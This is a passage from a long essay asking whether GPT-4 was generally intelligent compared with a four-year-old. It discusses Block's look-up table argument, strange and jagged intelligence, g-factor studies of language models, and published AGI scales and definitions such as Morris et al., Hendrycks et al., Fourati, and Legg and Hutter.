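Chen and colleagues concede that language models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", but they deny that intelligence requires this. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner replies that *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, as well as carrying knowledge from one subject to another. He thinks Chen and colleagues assert that autonomy is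 separate from intelligence without arguing for it.

In the blicket experiments, the researchers set the task, but the children chose the smaller goals needed to complete it, such as which blocks to try. A system that never chose its own smaller goals would be stuck as soon as a task required a step that nobody had specified. It is less clear that a system must also choose its overall task to be generally intelligent. An employee who works only on what her manager assigns is still generally intelligent, though she presumably has goals of her own outside work.

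GPT-4 was weak on the smaller goals. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set itself a series of steps, did barely better on GAIA than GPT-4 alone. This had changed a good deal by 2026. Chen and colleagues mention coding agents that can draft features and fix bugs once a user has started them off, and the ARC-AGI-3 games require a player to discover what counts as winning. These later systems do form goals in new situations, though usually while carrying out a user's request. Conner's objection is therefore much stronger against GPT-4 than against them.

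They also give reason to doubt Shalizi's claim that a model told to be an agent only writes like one. The claim was a good description of a chatbot playing a role. But if software carries out what the model writes, and the model reads the result and tries something else, the bug gets fixed, though one may still doubt that the system wants to fix it.

### Aunt Bertha's machine

The arguments about bodies and goals concern what a model lacks. The philosopher Ned Block has a more general argument, which would apply even to a machine that never gave a bad answer. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He describes a machine that can do this without any intelligence:

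1. People can type only a limited number of words in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.
3. The machine stores all these conversations.
4. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it, and prints the next line.
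5. After each further remark, it looks for a stored conversation that matches everything so far, and again prints the next line.

The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant because the grandmasters chose the moves. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

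He rules out only certain ways of producing answers, and does not require a machine to work as people do. If Martians turned out to think by very different methods, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also says that if a machine's makers gave it general ways to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than theirs.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals that it lacks intelligence. A more common reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the questioner typed only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each, the programmers would need answers to 10^100 inputs, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. GPT-4 fits in a data centre, so it cannot have a stored answer for every conversation. When it follows a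 newly invented instruction, it must be doing something more general than looking up the reply.

Maudlin, who used a look-up table against Chen and colleagues, calls the table's size "beside the point", because even an imaginary machine can show that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. He is right about this, but he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute. If nobody could build an unintelligent machine that answers everything well, then good answers to a wide enough range of new questions are still strong evidence of intelligence.

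Block's distinction between a system's own intelligence and an echo of someone else's is useful for judging real models, which can have some of both. GPT-4 was echoing its training data when it wrongly decoded a message in an unusual cipher as a famous saying, but it probably was not doing so when it applied the definition of a newly invented word.

### Why the same answer can count differently

Maudlin also thinks that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, because we know so much else about people. He compares judging intelligence to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He thinks it is rational to take into account that an AI "did not grow up, never went to school".

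As an example with invented numbers, suppose we initially think a child and a model each have a 50% chance of being able to track false beliefs, and each then passes a test.

| Who takes the test | Chance of passing with the ability | Chance of passing without it | Chance of having the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Model that has read many similar stories | 90% | 60% | 60% |

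The child and the model took the same test and got the same result, and our initial opinion of both was the same. The conclusions differ only because the model was likely to pass even without the ability. If the researchers wrote new stories with good controls that cut this chance to 10%, the model's pass would be as informative as the child's. So Maudlin's point is a good reason to test machines more strictly than children, but not to dismiss whatever they do.

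Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, compare language in people and in models using four questions that biologists ask about animal behaviour: how it develops, how it works, how it evolved and what it is for. They find similarities only in what language is for, and these are limited because the models imitate writing, a small part of human language. They say that studying a model's text to learn about human language is a bit like studying a Cessna aeroplane to learn how birds fly.

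This is a sound warning against using GPT-4's successes to explain how children think. But it does not show that GPT-4 could not think, since a Cessna really does fly, although it is not built like a bird and did not develop like one. Block and the people he criticises disagree about whether thinking is like flying in this respect, so that anything that does it well enough is really doing it.

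## Can so uneven a set of abilities be called general?

GPT-4 passed a law exam and did about as well as six-year-olds on false-belief stories, yet it failed most of a set of simple ARC puzzles. Critics often argue from a failure like this to the conclusion that the model was not generally intelligent. If X stands for the missing ability, the argument goes:

1. Anything with general intelligence can do X.
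2. Young children can do X.
3. GPT-4 cannot do X.
4. So GPT-4 does not have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from claims 1 and 3 alone. The claim about children defends claim 1 against an obvious objection. Most people accept that young children have some general intelligence, so if children could not do X, general intelligence could not require it. But the fact that children can do X doesn't show that general intelligence requires it, since nearly all young children can also run and laugh, and general intelligence requires neither.

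The argument therefore depends mostly on whether general intelligence requires X. One way to check is to look for a person who cannot do X but is clearly intelligent.

Many six-year-olds can tie shoelaces and GPT-4 cannot, but this does not show that GPT-4 lacks general intelligence. GPT-4 cannot tie them because it has no hands, and nobody thinks people without hands are less intelligent for that reason.

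Fine vision isn't necessary for general intelligence either, because blind people are generally intelligent. But an ability can add to general intelligence without being necessary for it, and it would be odd to say that vision has nothing to do with intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, and that an account of intelligence without it would omit a large part of most people's thinking. They say the same of grasping things with five fingers, so even tying shoelaces takes some intelligence.

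Causal discovery is a better candidate for an ability that general intelligence requires, because it is hard to think of anyone we would call generally intelligent who never works out what causes what. But the evidence about GPT-4 is weaker here, because the blicket studies gave no scores for it. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as breadth can also deny that any single ability is necessary, including this one.

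A critic could instead point to many failures. A blind person lacks one sense and can do nearly everything else, whereas GPT-4 had gaps in vision, planning, unusual ciphers and learning from a single example. This is a better argument, but it is no longer a proof, because the critic would have to say how many gaps a general intelligence can have and which ones matter most.

### Strange intelligence

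Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think people exaggerate the importance of odd failures because they imagine intelligence as a line, with narrow programs near the bottom, people further up, and superintelligence at the top. If minds lay on such a line, a mistake that no person would make could show that a machine was far below us.

They reject the human level as the standard for general intelligence, partly because it keeps moving. Mastery of chess counted as a peak of intellect until computers achieved it. The standard is also arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, so machines could just as well be measured against apes. More fundamentally, they doubt that "general intelligence" names a single measurable thing. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call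 it more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it works. But there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them.

People do badly in most of these environments. We can't live in the deep sea, detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. A language model on a server in the desert with no power would fail too, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think blaming it for that would be like a dolphin blaming us for doing badly in the ocean.

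They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have encountered. We should expect a strange intelligence to be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and to make mistakes that look absurd to us.

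Their main example is programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a completely different label. Gary Marcus and others took this as evidence that such programs had learned nothing deep. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and we do not conclude that people lack general intelligence.

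The comparison with illusions works for isolated errors, but someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them and accept the result. It would be more worrying if they measured the lines and still believed them unequal. GPT-4 wrongly decoded a message as a famous saying even though its prompt contained the cipher's rule, which gave it the means to check its answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also limit their conclusion to failures on one task or a small range of tasks. That answers the argument about shoelaces, but it doesn't cover GPT-4's poor results on GAIA, because GAIA's questions called for many different everyday skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to success, so a high IQ score would not show that a machine has broad abilities either.

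### Are people generally intelligent?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that even people lack general intelligence. The four researchers include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If they are right, children are not generally intelligent, so nobody can cite them as a reason to call GPT-4 generally intelligent.

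They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects, and that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. It is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

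Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to argue that people are general because a person can learn almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. These occupations are all things people can learn, so anyone who argues this way is defining generality by what people can do and then concluding that people are general.

Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. They distinguish general intelligence from universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every possible environment. They consider the brain general in roughly the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

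The objection from Hassabis and Musk would count too many things as generally intelligent. With unlimited time and paper, a clerk who understood nothing could carry out any computation by following rules, and so could ENIAC with unlimited memory, but that would not make either of them generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, set the standard too high. A general store differs from a shoe shop because it sells many kinds of goods, even though it does not sell everything.

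Carlsen is also a strange example for them to choose. His losses to computers show a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many things people can learn. Our distant ancestors didn't need chess to survive, so an ordinary child's ability to learn it suggests that human learning extends well beyond the tasks evolution prepared us for.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with it could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This changes the question about GPT-4, but the comparison with children is still relevant because we can compare how fast each learns a new task. On the harder puzzles at the Amsterdam science museum, for instance, nine- to eleven-year-olds gained more from a single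 example than GPT-4 did.

### When one skill does not predict the next

Melanie Mitchell is more troubled by uneven abilities than Chilson and Schwitzgebel are. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she writes that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but in AI systems it does not. Her example is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant remarks like this. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the five small kiwis too, but Mitchell gives no children's scores for comparison.

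We would not doubt a good lawyer's legal ability because she was bad at mazes. But if a model solves a problem in one wording and fails in another, we may have been wrong to think it had the ability at all. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. In a 2018 case, a neural network that seemed good at recognising malignant skin lesions was partly responding to rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions than of benign ones.

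Mitchell infers that any internal models of the world AI systems have are unlike ours, and that benchmarks and tests designed for people are poor guides to how a system will perform in real life.

Her conclusion about tests has the most support, since GPT-4's results often depended on whether the material was familiar. Her explanation of the unevenness is more speculative. She thinks language models differ from people because people have bodies, seek out information and care what happens to them. She may be right, but the kiwi problem does not obviously require a body, and training data that covers some kinds of problem much better than others might explain the same failures.

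Mitchell says that the models' intelligence is unlike ours, not that they have none, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel also believe it is unlike ours. Their own definition gives them reason to worry about reworded problems, because a new wording is a small change in the environment. A system that succeeds only with the old wording achieves its goal in fewer environments, so it is less general by their standard.

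### Is there a g factor among models?

Mitchell's claim that one skill does not predict another seems to conflict with several statistical studies. The researchers treat each model as a test-taker and look for a general factor, the equivalent of g in people, that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, leaving 591. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's mental tests. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, while the figure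 for people is 40 to 50%.

Other researchers have found something similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a general factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. But in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues concluded from 29 models and 27 tasks that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors fitted their data better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

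Even a very strong general factor is compatible with the unevenness that Mitchell describes, because a correlation depends on how models compare with each other, not on how well they do. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on law, and 5, 7 and 9 on mazes. The correlation is perfect, yet all three models are good at law and terrible at mazes.

It is also unclear what the factor measures. One possibility is model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that size could account for 47% of the variation in the main factor, which leaves more than half unexplained. An effect of size doesn't count against general ability as cheating would, because having more parameters may make a model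 more able.

Another possible explanation is that later models are better at nearly everything, as with the eleven models in Kosinski's false-belief study. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked this with 19 models and five benchmarks. One factor explained 90% of the variance, and still explained 77% after he removed the general improvement over time. Shared training data remains a possible explanation, because developers train their models on much of the same internet text.

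Krakauer also found that the factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, including GPT-4, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. He thinks developers had all been improving their models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, and then began to specialise. This is plausible, but two groups of seven models are very little evidence, and he calls results from such small samples provisional.

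Krakauer offers further evidence of specialisation, but it is weaker than it looks. When he removed the general factor, most pairs of tests became negatively correlated, which he interprets as models giving up one skill to gain another. But the five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's five scores then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. This arithmetic would produce an average correlation of around −0.25 for almost any set of models, and he found −0.24.

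The tests may also be too alike. Ilić and Gignac used no tests of spatial ability, and their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated almost perfectly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Similarity is probably not the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate on average at only 0.55 to 0.60 among people. Still, a set of tests that included mazes and hidden blocks might well have produced a weaker factor.

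*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) raises a more basic doubt by defining intelligence as the greatest capacity to achieve *novel* goals and calling success at practised tasks achievement or expertise. Two college students who practised memorising strings of digits for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits, while a typical adult manages about seven. Such training rarely helps with anything else, and in another study practice with digits did not even improve memory for letters. A language model trained on questions like those in a test may also score highly because of practice.

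If each model had practised only a few skills, its scores on different tests should not have risen together so consistently. But developers can prepare a model for many tests at once, which raises all its scores without improving it at new tasks. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

A general factor in language models' test scores would not tell us whether GPT-4 was generally intelligent in the sense people argued about in 2023. Psychologists have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer. Gignac and Szodorai accept that general intelligence in their sense can exist at any level, so a group of very weak models could show it too. None of the language model studies included children. A general score may rank one model above another, but it does not place a four-year-old, whose strengths lie mostly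 in things the benchmarks leave out.

### Five invented scores

Comparing a model with a child on one scale requires a way to combine each one's scores into a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula that gives a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, and say that another, about equally plausible formula will always give a very different result. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how easily this can happen.

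| Ability | Model | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 95 | 25 |
| Explaining things in words | 90 | 30 |
| Solving exam problems | 80 | 20 |
| Working out causes | 10 | 70 |
| Following a line in a picture | 5 | 70 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **56** | **43** |
| **Geometric mean** | **32** | **37** |
| **Lowest score** | **5** | **20** |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the scores divided by five. It puts the model well ahead. For the geometric mean, one multiplies the five scores together and takes the fifth root:

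`model: (95 × 90 × 80 × 10 × 5)^(1/5) ≈ 32`

`child: (25 × 30 × 20 × 70 × 70)^(1/5) ≈ 37`

The child is now ahead, and further ahead if only the lowest score counts, although neither her abilities nor the AI system's have changed.

These methods differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the arithmetic mean, ten more points for factual knowledge raise the result as much as ten more for working out causes. With the geometric mean, raising the model's score for causes from 10 to 20 helps as much as doubling any other score. If the lowest score is used, strengths cannot make up for weaknesses at all. This last method is close to the argument from failure, because it treats every ability on the list as necessary.

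Weak abilities arguably deserve more weight, because many tasks need several abilities together. Someone who can find the right figures but cannot divide them will still get the wrong answer. But a blind person would score zero for following a line in a picture, so her geometric mean and lowest score would both be zero, however brilliant she was at everything else. The arithmetic mean avoids this absurd result. But it would give 60 to a machine that scored perfectly on the first three abilities and zero on working out causes and seeing, which seems generous if the question is whether the machine's intelligence is general.

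Someone who prefers the arithmetic mean must also decide how much weight to give each ability. In the table, working out causes and following a line together get two-fifths of the weight. If they got slightly more than half, the child would score higher on this measure too.

The choice of tests matters as much as the formula. Suppose the tester replaces the factual knowledge test with separate tests of law, medicine and history, and the model scores 95 and the child 25 on each. With seven scores instead of five, the model now has the higher geometric mean, about 44 to the child's 33, although its lowest score is still below the child's.

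## What do the published definitions and scales say about a 2023 system?

If the choice of tests and averages can decide whether a model outranks a child, the choices researchers have made matter. Several have published a definition or scale of general intelligence, and a few have used one to judge GPT-4 or other chatbots of 2023. None scored a four-year-old, but their rules usually suggest roughly how one would do.

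### Two axes and five levels

In November 2023, a month after the Noema essay, a group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviewed nine earlier definitions and found problems with each. For example, defining an AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The group included Shane Legg, whom Marcus and Davis had asked about the Noema essay.

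The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
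| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults.

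Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading chatbots were "competent" at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. They therefore classified the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". No system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI.

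The scale by Morris and colleagues puts the chatbots in its general column, which gives some support to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Morris and colleagues agreed with them that generality is crucial, but insisted that a system that writes code or does mathematics must also get it right reliably. They placed the definition of AGI in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's Noema essay at level 1 too. It is unclear whether an "Emerging AGI" is a weak AGI or something that might become one, since they describe the scale as covering both AGI and its precursors. They classed language models as competent narrow AI only for particular tasks, though Krakauer summarises them as giving current systems that label.

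The placement was an estimate, because the group had no agreed set of tasks for testing systems. They also offered two rules that can conflict. Under the first, a system falls short of a level if it cannot do some tasks that people typically can. Under the second, it reaches the level if it passes a very high percentage of a broad set of tasks, though probably not all of them. Even with plugins, GPT-4 failed more than two-thirds of GAIA's easiest questions, which required little more than looking things up and simple reasoning. It might therefore not have reached even level 1 under the first rule, and nobody can apply the second without a list of tasks.

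Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, which brings back the dispute over whether in-context learning counts as learning. They put "learn" in quotation marks when they describe the Noema essay's claim that models learn from examples in a prompt. But if such learning does not count, it is hard to see how GPT-4 qualified for the general column.

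A four-year-old meets the requirement to learn new skills easily. She reaches level 1 by definition if "an unskilled human" includes children. If the phrase means an adult without special training, she falls short on most of the tasks such a scale would probably include, because she cannot read. She is far below level 2. GPT-4 therefore rates the same as her or higher, mainly because adults are the standard of comparison.

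### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus is among the paper's more than thirty authors.

Krakauer observes that AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without using psychologists' work on measuring it. But Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of studying which test scores rise and fall together. It has three levels: the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a route through a maze, at the bottom.

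*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the scheme to a list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. Each of the remaining ten counts for 10% of the total score. This table shows how many percentage points, out of ten, two models earned for each ability.

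| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
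| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities. Most of its points came from what a model can learn by reading. It earned 18 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 9 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities. GPT-5, from 2025, earned 29 of the 30 and 28 of the 70.

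Some of the zeros seem too low. The zero for vision is for GPT-4 without image input, whereas GPT-4V could usually identify what had changed in a KiVA puzzle. But if GPT-4 had received the four points that GPT-5 did for vision, its total would still have been only 31%.

The zero for on-the-spot reasoning is more surprising, because two of that section's ten points are for theory of mind, and GPT-4 had solved three-quarters of Kosinski's false-belief tasks under strict marking. In a sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues, Mary carries a can of Pringles to the cashier, and the model must say whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-4's reasoning "negligible". But they published scores in whole percentage points, so GPT-4 may have answered some questions correctly and still scored zero because it fell short of an educated adult's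 standard.

The part of the scheme closest to the blicket test is adaptation, which the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures. In that test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right or wrong. Adaptation is worth only one point in a hundred, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned it. Induction, or finding the rule behind what one observes, is worth four. Someone who thinks that working out how new things behave is central to intelligence would give these abilities much more weight, which would lower GPT-4's total further.

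### How much does amnesia matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. Their sample tasks include naming someone the system met yesterday and summarising the end of a draft novel it read the day before. Without lasting memory, a model must be given the same background again in every conversation. They describe this as a form of amnesia, the word Matuschak had used. A user can hide the problem by pasting a whole project into a very long prompt each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this becomes impractical for work that builds up over days or weeks.

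Few of us would say that people with severe amnesia are no longer generally intelligent, though. Some people cannot form lasting new memories after a brain injury, but they can still hold a conversation, solve a problem in front of them and use what they learned earlier in life. GPT-4 was in a similar position, since it had learned a great deal before its parameters became fixed. The comparison is limited, because these people can still reason about new problems, and GPT-4 scored zero for that as well.

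A four-year-old would earn points for very different abilities than GPT-4 does. She can recognise objects and voices, talk naturally, and remember who came to the house yesterday. She would get almost no points for reading and writing or for mathematics. Her scores for memory and vision are uncertain because the standard is an adult's. Her total might be higher or lower than GPT-4's 27%, but it would certainly be far below 100%.

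Many adults would also score below 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of a constant in an integral. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area, which is more than having a college degree. A lower score therefore shows that GPT-4 was not AGI as they define it, but it cannot show that GPT-4, or a person, lacks general intelligence in the everyday sense.

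*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, reaches the same verdict on the systems tested in 2025. It rates the scheme highly for drawing on a century of test construction and for stating exactly whom a machine has to match. It also finds it unclear whether a machine passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. This would matter for GPT-4, whose results often changed with the prompt.

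### A stricter average

When ten ability scores are added up, a high score for knowledge can make up for a lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores with it. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which fits awkwardly with a simple sum.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the results so that weak abilities count for more. The method uses a family of averages, in which s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages:

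`average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)`

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores lower even more. Fourati's final score is the average of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Final score |
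|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, slightly above the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues now report.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, which keeps a single zero from making the whole mean zero. If that number were one point out of 100, GPT-5's mean would be about 39%, so the final scores depend partly on how Fourati treats zeros.

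Fourati argues that the stricter scores agree better with results on other hard tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's stricter score of 24% than to its less strict score of 58%. GPT-4's stricter score of 7% is close to the roughly 6% it scored on a difficult set of reasoning problems. But percentages on different tests need not mean the same thing, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

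Fourati's measure may count missing abilities too heavily. Fourati holds that a system that fails completely at memory or perception cannot be general, whatever its average. But a four-year-old who cannot read or do algebra would also have some scores near zero, and the measure would lower her overall score for them, as it does GPT-4's.

### Every environment a computer could produce

All these scores depend on someone's opinion about which abilities matter and how much. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to replace such opinions with mathematics. They based their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on what many psychologists' definitions had in common, and then turned it into a formula:

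`Υ(π) = sum over every μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)`

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It can never exceed 1.
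- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within this limit.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many will land heads, keeps both coins if right, and then plays again. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will eventually notice and change its guess. The formula rewards this kind of learning across every possible game and puzzle at once.

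The weights make simple environments count for much more than complex ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

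Deep Blue plays chess superbly but has very low universal intelligence. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue cannot do anything in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. This matches Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's distinction between narrow and general systems, but Legg and Hutter make it a matter of degree.

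As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score for GPT-4 or any other agent, because that would require finding shortest programs. There are also infinitely many environments to try. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning a calculation can get ever closer to the answer without showing how close it is. This makes it difficult to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition should capture an idea as cleanly as possible, and that finding good tests for it is a separate job.

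The formula also depends on the choice of programming language, because that affects the length of each program. Legg and Hutter say that this makes little difference for reasonable languages, but a 10-bit difference in length changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to making good decisions in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. That objection matters for children because a kitchen or a playground would take an enormous program to describe, so a child's skill at coping with one would add almost nothing to the child's score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people might score no higher than some learning programs.

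They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. On one view she is very intelligent because she learns so fast, and on another her intelligence is low but will grow. They think the two views differ over whether someone has to manage a task at once or may take time to learn it first. Their measure adds up rewards over the whole future, so an agent that starts badly can still do well if it learns. A child has decades to improve. GPT-4 could learn only from what fitted in its prompt, so in a long game it would eventually lose the record of its early attempts. This suggests the child would do better in environments that take a long time to master, but nobody can say which of them would have the higher total.

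### Five minutes of conversation

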